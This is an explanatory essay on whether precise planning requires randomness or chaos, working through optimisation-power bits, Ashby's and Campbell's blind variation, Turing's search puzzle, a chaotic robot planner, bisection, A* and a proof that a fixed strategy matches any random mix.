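# Does effective planning need randomness in the search for plans?

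## Search, targets and the kinds of randomness

Planning means finding a course of action that will achieve a goal. For most goals, far more courses of action fail than work, so a planner, whether a person, an animal or a computer program, has to search for the few that work. Many planning programs use random numbers in this search, and animal brains are noisy. According to one argument, a planner can aim precisely only if its thinking contains randomness or chaos. If that is true, the noise a planner needs might also occasionally make it act against its own goal.

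Search here means a process that takes in a goal and returns a plan meant to reach it. For example, a bicycle courier must get a parcel across a city by nine o'clock. Her way forks twelve times, and she can turn left or right at each fork, so she has 2¹², or 4,096, routes to choose from. Every route reaches the address, but traffic and road works leave only one fast enough.

She first proposes candidates: last week's route, then the same route with one turn changed, then a way along the river. She evaluates each candidate by giving it a score, in her case an estimate in minutes based on the map and what she remembers of the traffic. She then chooses one based on the scores, usually the quickest, and acts by riding it.

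Noise is random variation inside the planner, whether deliberate or unavoidable, and it can enter at any of these stages. With the same map and the same parcel, the courier may think of different routes on Tuesday than she did on Monday. She may estimate that a street takes four minutes, then an hour later estimate six. She may toss a coin between the two quickest routes, or miss a turn on the road. The extreme case is a traveller who doesn't search at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* quotes an example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which someone enters a labyrinth at eleven and tosses a coin at every branch. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42% at the start, 26% after a bad half hour and 78% after a lucky quarter of an hour. She may well get there, but her choice of turns doesn't depend on where the centre is.

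The stages are less tidy in practice than in the description. The courier will probably choose a bridge first and the side streets later, and route-finding software finds the best routes to intermediate junctions without listing most of the complete routes. A planner can choose one of 4,096 routes after examining only a handful.

### How small the target is

The target is the set of outcomes that count as reaching the goal, and the smaller its share of all outcomes, the more precise the aim has to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, put a number on this. His measure needs a ranking of outcomes from worse to better and some way of counting them. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one the planner reached, divide by the total, and call the result p. The planner's "optimisation power" in bits is then

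log₂(1/p).

For the courier, p is 1/4,096. Since 4,096 is 2 to the 12th power, her target takes 12 bits. A target half as large takes one more bit. If four routes were fast enough, the target would take 10 bits.

Someone who picks routes at random, without remembering which have failed, needs 4,096 tries on average to hit a 12-bit target, and has about a 63% chance of hitting it within that many. A 100-bit target takes about 10³⁰ tries on average (a figure Yudkowsky uses in a companion essay, *Worse Than Random*), which is too many for anyone to hit it by luck.

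The score depends on what one counts as unplanned. Suppose every courier knows which bridge leads to the address, and that this settles the first four forks. If one counts only the routes over that bridge, one in 256 succeeds, so the same ride scores 8 bits. Yudkowsky notes that people judge cleverness in this way, giving little credit for a solution they find obvious even though a chimpanzee might never find it. A later review of such proposals, *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, uses as its baseline the outcome expected if one did nothing or took some default action. If the courier does nothing, the parcel almost certainly stays in the depot, so against that baseline the ride scores far more than 12 bits.

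The target also has to be chosen independently of the result. Thirty coin tosses always produce a string that had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, so anyone who declares afterwards that this string was the goal can claim 30 bits. Yudkowsky's answer is that attributing a goal to something is justified only if it improves predictions of what happens next.

One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that the measure does not include the number of trials, an omission that matters a good deal for the question of noise. A courier who reads the map well, one who has tried every route over the years and one who tossed coins and got lucky this morning all score 12 bits. Yudkowsky replied to a related comment that he was leaving aside how much effort a search takes. He does allow for luck, since a plan can be graded by its expected result instead of a single outcome if its probable consequences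 are known or can be measured repeatedly. The coin-tosser would then score lower, because tossing coins would usually make him late, but the measure would still not distinguish a planner that uses randomness from one that follows a fixed rule. Other readers argued over whether draughts takes any optimisation now that a program can play it perfectly by rote, and one sensibly answered that finding a deterministic solution may still have required optimisation.

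### Five things people call random

A process is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever its inputs and starting state are the same. People use "random" to mean "not deterministic", but also to mean "disorderly", "unknown" or "unpredictable". A process can be random in one of these senses without being random in the others.

In true randomness, which philosophers call chance, the same physical state can lead to different results, each with its own probability. A radioactive atom, for example, has a certain chance of decaying within the year, whatever anyone believes about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on the orthodox reading of quantum mechanics some measurements of a particle's spin have two equally likely results, and no earlier property of the particle settles which one occurs. Other readings make quantum mechanics deterministic, so it remains open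 whether the world contains any true randomness. If it does, a courier who let radioactive decays decide her turns at even odds would be using it. Her turns could still look orderly, since twelve lefts in a row have the same 1 in 4,096 chance as any other sequence of twelve turns. The philosopher Thomas Icard makes the general point that a chance process can produce an object that isn't random, in the sense that a short description captures it completely.

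Pseudorandom numbers come from a fixed rule but look random enough for the use at hand. One such rule multiplies a number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and so on, through all sixteen values from 0 to 15, before returning to 7. If the courier turns left on numbers below 8 and right on the others, her route shows no obvious pattern. But if she turns left on odd numbers and right on even ones, her turns alternate, because this generator alternates between odd and even. Serious generators have regularities that are far harder to detect. The widely used Mersenne Twister runs through 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 steps before it repeats, but starting it twice from the same number, called the seed, produces the same sequence. Programs often take the seed from the computer's clock. If the starting time is a matter of chance, the seed is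 the only source of chance in the sequence.

Chaos is also deterministic, though its unpredictability has a different source. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until nobody can predict the outcome. The textbook example is the baker's transformation, which stretches a square to twice its width, cuts it and stacks the halves. Along the horizontal direction, this amounts to doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping any whole part. A series that starts from 0.3 continues 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8. If a second series starts from 0.3001, the gap between the two doubles at every step. For ten steps both numbers fall in the same half of the interval, but at the eleventh one is 0.4 and the other is about 0.6. For almost every starting point (0.3 is an exception, since its series soon repeats), the record of which half each number falls in has the statistics of a fair coin. Yet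 the starting point determines the whole record, because each step only reveals the next binary digit of the starting number. Edward Lorenz's model of convection in the atmosphere is a more realistic chaotic system, and the weather seems to behave in much the same way.

A planner whose variation came entirely from a seeded generator or a chaotic circuit would be deterministic. It would return the same plan whenever it was given the same inputs and started from exactly the same state. An engineer can easily restore the generator's starting state by recording the seed. A planner that used the chaotic circuit would still be deterministic, even though restoring the circuit's state may be impossible in practice because no instrument can measure a voltage exactly.

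The planner's own uncertainty is different again, because it can exist even when nothing varies. *Worse Than Random* describes a push-button lock with a fixed code of four numbers, each chosen from twenty, which allows 160,000 combinations. Someone who does not know the code should give each combination a probability of 1/160,000 and, after 0-0-0-0 fails, give each of the others 1/159,999. These probabilities describe what the person knows about the lock. The person can work them out without any randomness in their reasoning.

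Lastly, an action may be unpredictable to others. *Randomness is Unpredictability* (Eagle, 2005) discusses a thought experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher, in which a woman claims she can taste whether the milk was poured before the tea. The experimenters give her eight cups, four of them milk-first, in an order she cannot guess. The order is random to her but not to the experimenters, who have a list of it, which they need to check her answers. Eagle bases his definition of randomness on cases like this. He calls an event random for a given predictor, using a given theory, when the present evidence leaves the event's probability unchanged.

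Timothy Williamson put an awkward case to Eagle, in which a weak chess player cannot foresee the moves of a much stronger opponent. Eagle thinks those moves are not random, partly because the opponent could predict them himself and partly because the weak player can work out the strategy behind them when going over the game afterwards. The same reasoning applies to planners in general. An onlooker who cannot foresee what a planner will do next has no reason yet to suppose that it contains a source of randomness, since a planner more skilled than the onlooker would be just as hard to predict.

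### Necessary, useful or merely present

The claim that planning needs randomness can mean that no planner could aim precisely without noise. People who make it often have evidence only that some planners do better with noise, or that planners contain noise, whatever its effect. The question here is whether noise is necessary, and neither kind of evidence settles that.

Suppose that a hundred of the courier's 4,096 routes are fast enough, and that she has time to check only fifty. If she checks them in alphabetical order, beginning with twelve lefts, all fifty share the same first six turns, and a closed bridge just after the sixth turn would rule out every one. Fifty routes drawn at random would give her about a 70% chance of finding a fast one, so randomness helps her compared with a bad list. But she could also check every eighty-first route on the list, which spreads her checks about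 as widely without any randomness. Yudkowsky's *Worse Than Random* makes a general argument of this kind. Programmers do use pseudorandom numbers, often because exploiting everything they know about a problem would take more computing than it saved. That is a good reason to use them, but it shows only that they help, not that planning needs them.

The presence of noise in a living system does not show that noise helps it work. *Worse Than Random* points out that living things cannot avoid noise, so they adapt to it and may misbehave without it. The essay compares this to birds adapted to gravity. If the Earth's pull weakened, birds might lurch upwards as their wings overcompensated, but that would not mean gravity helps them fly. Similarly, a researcher who reduces the noise in a circuit and sees it perform worse may have found only that the circuit is tuned to its usual noise.

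Anyone who claims that planning needs randomness also has to specify how much work the planner is allowed to do. If the traffic never changed, the courier could ride one route each morning in alphabetical order and would find the fast one in a little over eleven years at most, without any randomness. This refutes the claim that a noise-free planner cannot hit a 12-bit target at all, but leaves open whether it can do so with about as much work as a noisy one.

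## The argument that precise aim needs noisy search

The case for noise has four steps:

1. Plans that hit a precise target are rare among all possible plans.
2. The planner does not know beforehand where the good plans lie.
3. An orderly procedure searches only where the planner's existing beliefs point, so it misses whole regions or gets stuck.
4. Only noise or chaos can free the search from those beliefs.

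Anyone who accepts all four steps must conclude that every planner capable of precise aim contains noise or chaos. If so, designers who removed the noise for fear that it might work against the goal would also ruin the planner's aim. This version of the argument is a reconstruction, since different writers defend different steps. Arie, Endo and colleagues (2009) come closest to stating the whole argument in *Creating novel goal-directed actions at criticality*, where they conclude from work with a robot that creative behaviour requires chaos in the brain's cortex.

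### Rare plans in unknown places

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby (1956) illustrated the rarity of good answers with a trigonometric equation of 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50 letters and signs, the equation is one of about 2⁷³ possible strings. A child doodling at random might still write it. By Ashby's calculation, if a molecule's turns to the left and right are read as binary digits, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than 100,000 times a second. They produce false equations just as readily. Ashby concluded that new ideas are easy to generate but hard to select among. He wrote that a child who learns mathematics becomes "not more but less productive", because the child stops writing wrong equations.

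Ashby proposed to build a problem-solver on this principle. A source of random variation, such as a noisy vacuum tube, would keep changing the state of a system while a second device tested the results against the goal. Once a state passed, the second device would shut off the variation.

The psychologist Donald Campbell described human thought in similar terms in 1960 and called the process "blind variation and selective retention". On his theory, people solve new problems by producing ideas without knowing which will work and keeping the ones that do. Campbell explained "blind" mostly by example. The theory's main advocate today, Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, defines it with three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, p, is the probability that the idea comes to mind straight away. The second, u, is how useful the idea turns out to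 be, and the third, v, is how much the thinker knew about its usefulness beforehand. The creativity of the idea is then

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v),

and an idea is blind to the extent that v is close to 0. An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 scores about 0.41. If the courier finds a fast route that she would hardly ever have thought of and had no reason to expect to work, it scores close to 1.

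This formula makes blindness necessary for creativity only because the definition of creativity includes it. A planner needs to hit its target, which it can do without being creative in this sense. Simonton's own example is a mathematician who solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula. The answer is right every time and, by Simonton's measure, involves no creativity. He grants that the theory can look like a tautology but maintains that it yields predictions that could fail.

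Other psychologists object that expertise guides creative ideas, so they aren't blind. Simonton replies that an idea can be partly guided and partly blind. He measures guidance by the product p × u × v, and an idea with p = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0.5 scores 0.25 for both guidance and creativity. If he is right, the second step of the argument holds to varying degrees. A planner usually knows something about where the good plans are, and it has to search less when it knows more.

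People who discuss reasoning and AI online call the same idea "babble and prune". The mind babbles a stream of candidate ideas, then prunes the bad ones. Babbling is automatic, while pruning is partly deliberate. With practice, some of the filters seem to become part of the babbling, so better candidates come up in the first place. The babble feels random to the person thinking, but that is weak evidence of noise, because a search through a very large space tends to look random to anyone who doesn't know how it works.

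### How orderly search fails

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought it "probably wise" to give a learning machine a random element. He compared random with systematic search on a small puzzle, which is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try 51, 52, 53 and so on, or pick numbers at random. Random picking requires no record of what one has tried, and although it may repeat a number, that matters little if there are several solutions. Systematic search may have to work through "an enormous block without any solutions" first. Turing suggested that the random method seems better for learning, which has many solutions because a great many forms of behaviour would satisfy a teacher. He added that evolution cannot search systematically, because nothing could keep a record of all the genetic combinations already tried.

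Systematic search does better than random search on the puzzle itself. The only solution is 81, which the systematic searcher reaches on the 31st try, while random picks with repeats take 149 tries on average. The systematic result depends on the starting point, since counting down from 199 takes 119 tries. A searcher who notices that the answer has to be a perfect square can find it on the second try, because the first squares above 50 are 64 and 81. Turing claimed only that a random element is useful, and his point about empty blocks is still true and a good reason to distrust an arbitrary order.

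Orderly search can also get stuck. Suppose the courier's usual route takes 31 minutes and she looks for a better one by changing one turn at a time, keeping a change only if it saves time. All twelve possible changes make the route slower. A 24-minute route on the other side of the river differs from hers in five turns, so her procedure will never reach it. Her route is a local optimum, a plan that is better than all slight variations of it but not the best plan available. Many computer programs use random numbers to escape local optima, for example by starting again from a random plan.

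### A robot that planned with chaos

Arie and colleagues support the last step, the claim that only noise or chaos will work, with an experiment. A tutor guided the arms of a small humanoid robot through five actions with a block, including knocking it over when it was standing and lifting it onto a pedestal when it was lying down. A neural network learned to predict, moment by moment, what the robot would see and how its arms would move. Part of the network, a group of 20 artificial neurons with connections fixed in advance, was chaotic. The network always generated the same sequence from the same starting state, and during training it learned a separate starting state, consisting of two numbers, for each action.

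The researchers then set the robot a new goal. The block started upright and had to end up lying on the pedestal, so the robot had to knock it over and then lift it, a combination the tutor had never shown. The robot planned with its arms still, while its network ran on its own predictions from 100 different starting states and a program compared the results with an image of the goal. One matched. Most of the others combined trained actions in orders that did not reach the goal. The match was also sensitive to small changes in its starting state. When the researchers shifted both starting numbers by 0.01, the imagined sequence stayed almost the same until the end, when the block stood up on the pedestal by itself.

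In a separate test, the researchers replaced the chaotic neurons with a network that settles into regular cycles. The imagined sequences varied much less, and none reached the goal. The researchers took this as a sign that chaos might be essential.

The plan search, however, used no random numbers. The 100 starting states formed a regular grid of ten values for each of two numbers, and the chaotic network was deterministic. Arie and colleagues mention random noise as another way to combine old actions into new ones, but they deliberately did not use it. If anything, their result counts against the claim that planners need randomness.

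The case for chaos is stronger, but the experiment compared it with only one alternative, which produced little variety. A program that listed every ordered pair of the five trained actions would have 25 plans to check, including "knock over, then lift onto the pedestal". The network in the experiment, however, did not store its actions as separate items that a program could list, since every neuron took part in every action. Chaos was a convenient way to get new combinations out of that kind of memory, but a planner with a different memory may not need it.

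The chaos that helped the robot propose a new plan also made the plan hard to carry out. The one matching plan failed when the robot tried it. In 40 further trials from starting states close to the match, the robot succeeded twice. Even a starting state that had worked once hardly ever worked again, because the chaotic network amplified small outside disturbances. After the researchers trained the network on the two successes, the robot reached the goal more than 70% of the time.

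### Wide coverage without noise

A searcher who wants to escape from mistaken beliefs needs candidate plans spread over the whole search space and some way of leaving dead ends. The argument's weak point is the inference that these require noise, because a fixed procedure can provide both.

Campbell's theory gives the argument much of its appeal, but Campbell never claimed that blind variations had to be random. Simonton used to treat "blind" as meaning "random", and he now calls this an unwarranted change to the theory. His list of ways to produce blind variations includes scans, grids and enumerations, for which he cites Campbell's 1960 paper. He also describes how James Watson, working out the structure of DNA with molecular models, had four possible arrangements of the bases and knew that one of them had to fit. As far as Watson knew, each had about a one in four chance, so trying them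 in turn counts as blind in Campbell's sense, even though it involves no randomness.

*Worse Than Random* gives an example in which random search beats a naive sweep and a better sweep beats both. Some combination locks open if each number is within two of the correct one. Suppose such a lock has fifty numbers on its dial and takes three of them, which makes 125,000 combinations. Each try then covers 125 combinations. Someone who works upwards one number at a time wastes most tries on combinations that earlier tries have already ruled out. Random tries are better spread and open the lock after about 1,000 attempts on average. But a sweep in steps of five covers every combination in exactly 1,000 tries and succeeds after about 500 on average. Like random search, this sweep doesn't depend on hunches about where the answer lies.

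Noise also doesn't free a search from all of the planner's beliefs. A random draw comes from a set of possibilities, each with some probability, and whoever designs the planner has to choose both the set and the probabilities. Someone who picks random numbers between 50 and 200 will never try 201, and the courier who tosses a coin at every fork will never put the parcel on a train.

The courier with the 31-minute route can escape her dead end by following a fixed rule. When all 12 single changes fail, she tries the 66 ways of changing two turns, then the 220 ways of changing three, and so on. She is certain to find the 24-minute route by the time she has tried all the five-turn changes, though that takes up to 1,585 trials, which may well be more than she has time for.

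The Homeostat, which Ashby built to demonstrate his principle, also depended less on noise than his description of the noisy vacuum tube suggests. It had four linked units, each with a needle, and was designed to keep all four needles steady at the centre. Whenever they failed to settle, the machine changed its own internal connections until they did. Ashby stressed that the designer had not foreseen which settings would work. But the machine took its new settings from a fixed list of about 300,000 combinations, which Ashby had drawn from a printed table of random numbers.

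### Twenty comparisons instead of a million

An engineer has to set a valve so that a tank fills to the right level. Only one of the valve's 1,048,576 (2²⁰) settings is right, and she has no idea which, so the first two steps of the argument hold for her. If she picks settings at random without keeping a record, and learns from a failed trial only that it failed, she will need about a million trials on average.

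Now suppose that each trial also shows whether the level is too low. She begins in the middle, at setting 524,288. If the level is too low, she discards the lower half of the settings, and otherwise she discards the upper half. She then tries the middle of the settings that remain, and continues in the same way. Each trial halves the number of settings left, so after 20 trials only one remains. This method, called bisection, hits a 20-bit target without any noise or chaos.

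Bisection works only if each comparison shows in which direction the target lies. The valve meets this condition because opening it further always raises the level. If the level rose and then fell again as the valve opened, the engineer could not tell from a "too low" reading which half to discard. Bisection cannot be used on a push-button lock either, because a failed try leaves the lock shut without showing in which direction to search. Noise would not supply the missing information, since a random try gets the same yes or no as any other.

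The valve example may seem too easy, because all the possibilities lie along one line. A route through a city is more like an ordinary plan, with many choices that depend on one another.

### Finding a route with A*

The standard method for such problems is A* (pronounced "A star"). The program keeps a list of the places it has reached. For each place, it adds the minutes taken so far to an estimate of the minutes still to go, and it continues from the place with the lowest total. The estimate is a heuristic, or rule of thumb. For a map, it can be the time needed to travel to the address in a straight line at top speed, which may be too low but is never too high.

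Suppose roads lead from the courier's depot to the market (2 minutes), the bridge (4 minutes) and the hill (3 minutes). Another road leads from the market to the canal (3 minutes), and the road from the canal to the address takes 8 minutes because of road works. A road also leads from the bridge to the station (3 minutes), and from there to the address (4 minutes). The straight-line estimates to the address are 7 minutes from the market, 6 from the bridge, 11 from the hill, and 4 each from the canal and the station.

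| Place the program continues from | What it adds to the list (minutes so far + estimate) |
|---|---|
| Depot | Market 2 + 7 = 9; bridge 4 + 6 = 10; hill 3 + 11 = 14 |
| Market (9) | Canal 5 + 4 = 9 |
| Canal (9) | Address by the canal 13 + 0 = 13 |
| Bridge (10) | Station 7 + 4 = 11 |
| Station (11) | Address by the station 11 + 0 = 11, which replaces 13 |
| Address (11) | Nothing: the search is over |

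The program first searches towards the market and the canal because they lie in the right direction. When it reaches the road works, the total for that route rises to 13, so the program returns to the bridge, which is still on the list at 10. It needs no random jump to abandon a route that looked promising. It stops once the address has the lowest total. The only other place left on the list is the hill, and since the estimates are never too high, no route over the hill can take less than 14 minutes. The program never examines the roads beyond the hill.

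A* saves work by reusing the solutions to smaller problems. For example, once it has found the quickest way to a station, it can use that result in every longer route through the station. As long as it breaks ties by a fixed rule, it returns the same route every time.

The guarantee depends on the estimates. The trip from the bridge to the address takes 7 minutes. If the estimate had been 10, the program would have listed the bridge at 14 minutes and accepted the 13-minute route by the canal. This is the kind of error described in the third step of the argument, where a mistaken belief keeps an orderly search from finding the best plan. Correcting the estimate would fix it, and so would setting every estimate to zero. With every estimate at zero, the program searches more widely, which takes more work, but it is still guaranteed to find the quickest route.

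### Where good proposals come from

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, think that human planning is more like A* than babble and prune. Someone planning a trip to the grocery shop usually finds a free hour in her calendar, picks the shop closest to where she will be then, and leaves the exact route for later, rather than imagining whole trips and rejecting the bad ones. Each decision rules out a large class of plans that she never has to consider.

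On this account, a search is general-purpose if it works for a fairly broad range of goals. Such a search can call itself to solve subproblems, such as finding a way to Sacramento when planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle. It can also produce its own heuristics by ignoring most of a problem's constraints and solving the easier problem that remains, which is how the straight-line estimate arises in A*. These heuristics depend more on the surroundings than on the goal. For a person with very little free time, starting with the calendar works as well for planning a holiday as for planning a meeting. The search may also involve some babbling and pruning, but on this account they are not the main way it finds plans.

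Others objected that a planner's success depends mainly on its ability to generate good proposals. A computer that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans and choose the best. It might consider ten, or a million. On the measure in bits, choosing the best of ten random plans counts for about 3, and choosing the best of a million for about 20. If the target takes 100 bits, then even with a million plans to choose from, the other 80 have to come from whatever generates the proposals.

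Defenders of general-purpose search answered that breaking a problem into parts is itself a way to generate good proposals, and that a person or machine facing an unfamiliar problem has few others. The two sides disagree about how much a trained system would rely on general methods rather than habits specific to its training, and nobody has settled the question.

Neither side's case depends on noise. A generator that contributes 80 bits must favour good plans enormously over bad ones, so it must contain a lot of knowledge about where the good plans lie. The argument for noise starts from nearly the opposite assumption, that the search is blind. Random variation might still produce different proposals from such a generator with little computation, but it could not provide the knowledge.

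One deterministic planner that succeeds is enough to refute the claim that precise aim requires noise or chaos, and the courier who rides every route in alphabetical order is one. Bisection and A* also succeed, and they do so quickly because their problems provide some guidance. Bisection can tell which direction to search, and A* has an estimate of the remaining distance that is never too high. Many harder problems provide neither kind of guidance, or provide it only through computation that takes longer than the planner has. The success of bisection and A* doesn't show whether a planner needs noise for those problems.

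## Why a fixed rule can match a random one

Bisection and A* rely on guidance from the problem, but a more general argument works even without it. Suppose a planner picks at random from several strategies, each a complete rule for what to do in every situation the planner may meet. At least one of those strategies would do as well by itself, on average, as the random choice does, where the average weights each situation by its probability.

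### The averaging proof

Suppose that the traffic now varies from day to day, and that the courier has to pick one of three routes before she knows what it will be like. The river route is fast enough on 70% of mornings, the market route on 50% and the hill route on 20%. She rolls a die and takes the river route on a 1, 2 or 3, the market route on a 4 or 5, and the hill route on a 6. Her chance of arriving on time is

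1/2 × 70% + 1/3 × 50% + 1/6 × 20% = 55%.

She would do better to take the river route every day. Loading the die can't get her past 70%, because any mix of the three routes gives a weighted average of 70, 50 and 20.

The general proof is just as short. Call the strategies s₁ to sₙ, write V(s) for the expected value of a strategy, and let the planner pick them with probabilities r₁ to rₙ. Then

V(random choice) = r₁V(s₁) + r₂V(s₂) + … + rₙV(sₙ) ≤ the largest of V(s₁), …, V(sₙ).

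This holds because replacing every value in the sum with the largest one can't make the sum smaller, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the new sum equals the largest value. The two sides are equal only if every strategy the planner might pick is tied for best. Tossing a coin between two routes tied for best therefore neither helps nor harms.

*Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) states the condition behind this result, which is that the measure of value must be convex. This means that a mixture is never worth more than the weighted average of its parts. Expected value is convex, so randomising can be strictly better only under some other measure, such as one that includes fairness. Icard notes that people often value random decisions for their fairness. For example, a parent with one sweet and two children may think a coin toss fairer than handing the sweet to either child. But if a planner's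 only goal is to hit its target, the relevant measure is the probability of hitting it, which is an average of the kind in the proof.

People often fail to act on this result. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Lawful Uncertainty*, discusses experiments in which people guessed the colour of the next card in a random sequence. If 70% of the cards are blue, someone who always guesses blue is right 70% of the time, and someone who always guesses red is right 30% of the time. Most people mixed the two, guessing blue about as often as blue cards came up, which gives

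0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%.

Even when people earned a nickel for each correct guess over a thousand trials, they chose the more common colour only 76% of the time. If 70% of the cards are blue, guessing this way makes them right about 60% of the time.

Yudkowsky points out that people didn't need to guess red to test hunches about a pattern, because they saw every card whatever they guessed and could have tested their hunches silently while betting on blue. Someone who goes to the same restaurant every week, by contrast, learns only about the dishes she orders, so it may be worth risking a bad meal to find a better dish. The proof covers this case too, because the strategies can be plans for the whole series of visits, such as "try a new dish on each of the first five visits, then keep ordering the best one". As Icard explains, a diner who could work out the probability of every way the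 series might go would follow the plan with the highest expected total.

### Programs that toss coins as they run

Search programs usually make many random choices, and the later ones depend on how the earlier ones turned out. Suppose a program tosses a coin ten times in each search. If it instead reads ten results from a list written beforehand, it becomes deterministic. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists, so running the original program amounts to picking one of 1,024 fixed programs at random. If the original solves 60% of its problems on average, at least one of the fixed programs solves 60% or more. Unless all of them solve exactly 60%, at least one solves more.

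Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, approvingly quotes a one-sentence version of this argument by a reader called Nominull. In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defends randomised algorithms against Yudkowsky but accepts the argument for any fixed distribution of inputs. Icard traces the idea to a theorem that the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950. The idea extends to every program that uses random numbers, as long as the program has finitely many possible inputs and we ignore the resources its computation uses.

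The proof shows that if random choices would free a search from the planner's mistaken beliefs, some fixed list of choices would too. This contradicts the claim that only noise can do so. An engineer can look for a good list by tossing the coin ten times and reusing the results in every search. Before she tosses, the resulting fixed program has an expected success rate of 60%, the same as the original program's. She can then test it on some problems and draw another list if it does badly. Ashby's Homeostat used a fixed list of this kind.

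### When noise helps

Programmers find that some programs work better with random numbers. *Worse Than Random* explains this with the example of a person standing in the middle of a lava pit. If the average place has a value of −10 and the middle of the pit has a value of −100, running in a random direction is better than staying put, but running towards the nearest edge is better still.

The essay claims that noise improves an algorithm only if some step was doing worse than random. This follows almost directly from the averaging proof. If replacing a fixed choice with a random draw improves the result, the fixed choice must have been worse than the average alternative. At least one alternative is as good as that average, so a better fixed choice exists.

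Yudkowsky adds that the programmer can usually use whatever knowledge of the problem exposed the bad step to build a better deterministic algorithm. This is a rule of thumb and doesn't follow from the proof. His main illustration is the push-button lock with 160,000 possible codes.

### Four ways to open a lock

Suppose a lock's code never changes and every code is equally likely to be the right one. Someone who enters 0-0-0-0 over and over will open the lock on the first try if that is the code, and will never open it otherwise.

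Someone who enters a random code each time, with no record of earlier tries, has a 1 in 160,000 chance on every try and so needs 160,000 tries on average. The chance of failing that many times in a row is

(1 − 1/160,000)¹⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

A third person tries the codes in order. The right code is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so she needs (1 + 160,000)/2 = 80,000.5 tries on average, and never more than 160,000. Someone who shuffles the list first and then tries the codes without repeating any has the same average and maximum.

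| Method | Average number of tries | Chance that the lock is still shut after 80,000 tries | After 160,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same code every time | No finite average | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| Random codes, repeats allowed | 160,000 | 61% | 37% |
| All codes in order | 80,000.5 | 50% | 0% |
| All codes in random order, no repeats | 80,000.5 | 50% | 0% |

The last two methods do equally well although only one is random, so the second method's improvement over the first doesn't show that guessing well requires randomness. The last two beat random guessing because they never repeat a failed code. This benefit builds up slowly. Guessing at random but avoiding the last code tried saves only about one try on average, while avoiding every failed code saves half the tries.

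A person who tries the codes in order needs to remember only the last one, while a person using a shuffled order has to keep the whole list. A pseudorandom rule gives a scrambled order without a list. For codes numbered from 0 to 159,999, one such rule multiplies the last code by 21, adds 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 160,000. It reaches every code once before repeating any.

Entering 0-0-0-0 again is foolish only because the code stays the same. If the lock picked a new code at random after every try, a failure would give no information about the next code, and all four methods would have the same 1 in 160,000 chance each time. One reader of *Worse Than Random* noticed that repetition even has a tiny advantage if the new code always differs from the old one. After 0-0-0-0 has failed, the chance that it is the new code is 1 in 159,999, while any other code has a slightly lower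 chance because it might be the one just replaced. So nobody can tell that a method is worse than random without knowing something about the lock. Someone who knows that the code is constant does better to rule out every failed code than to replace 0-0-0-0 with random guesses.

### Where the improvement comes from

Many programs improve a plan step by step, choosing at random among slight variations but favouring the better ones. In an example from *Worse Than Random*, four variations score 60, 55, 52 and 40, and the program picks them with probabilities of 80%, 10%, 9% and 1%. The average score after this step is 58.6, compared with 51.75 if the program picked all four with equal probability. The deterministic formula that sets the probabilities accounts for the whole difference. When such a program performs badly, programmers adjust this formula rather than look for purer randomness.

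Always taking the variation that scores 60 would do even better on this step, but a program that always takes the best variation can get stuck in a local optimum. The averaging proof therefore has to compare whole searches rather than single steps. Yudkowsky calls restarts from random plans surprisingly useful, because it may be enough for one start in a thousand to lead to a good plan. The averaging proof shows that some fixed list of a thousand starting plans works at least as well.

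Readers of the essay brought up measuring instruments as a counterexample, since random noise can recover information that an instrument loses by rounding. Suppose a gauge shows only whole numbers and the true level is 0.3. The gauge shows 0 every time, so taking more readings doesn't help. If a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 is added to the level before each reading, the gauge shows 1 about 30% of the time, and the average of many readings comes close to 0.3.

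Another reader replied that anyone who can add random amounts can add chosen amounts instead and get better results. With ten evenly spaced amounts from −0.45 to 0.45, three push a level of 0.3 up to a reading of 1, so the average reading is exactly 0.3. For other levels, the average is never off by more than 0.05. The average of ten readings with random amounts would typically be off by about 0.14. The gauge example fits the general claim, since taking the same reading every time is the same mistake as entering 0-0-0-0 every time.

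### What the proof assumes

The averaging proof needs a probability for each situation the planner may face, because a strategy has no expected value without these probabilities. Icard gives the example of an experimenter who will treat two of four patients. Two of the four share a trait that may affect their recovery, and she is certain that no other trait matters. In two of the six possible pairs, both patients have the trait or both lack it. If she chooses a pair by lot, she therefore has a one in three chance of being unable to separate the effect of the treatment from that of the trait. She can avoid this risk by treating one patient with the trait and one without it. But real experimenters are seldom certain which traits matter, and many would hesitate to put a probability on every trait that might matter.

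Someone who refuses to assign probabilities may have a reason to randomise. Suppose the courier knows that one of two bridges is closed but has no idea which. Whichever bridge she picks, she is certain to fail if that one is closed, while a coin toss gives her a 50% chance of success in either case. If she does assign probabilities and thinks the two cases equally likely, picking either bridge gives her the same 50% chance as tossing the coin.

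The proof also assumes that nobody reacts to the planner's rule. If the owner of the lock learns that a burglar will go through the codes in order, he can set the lock to the last code on the list, so that she needs all 160,000 tries. If she shuffles the list secretly, her average goes back to 80,000.5 whatever code he chooses. Yudkowsky makes an exception to his own rule for opponents of this kind, such as people trying to break a cipher, and writes that "entropy can act as an antidote to intelligence". In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* he considers a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows exactly how the player chooses. A series of moves that is good when it comes from a quantum device is bad if the opponent can work out the rule that produced it. Random play stops the opponent from exploiting the player, but she still wins only a third of the rounds.

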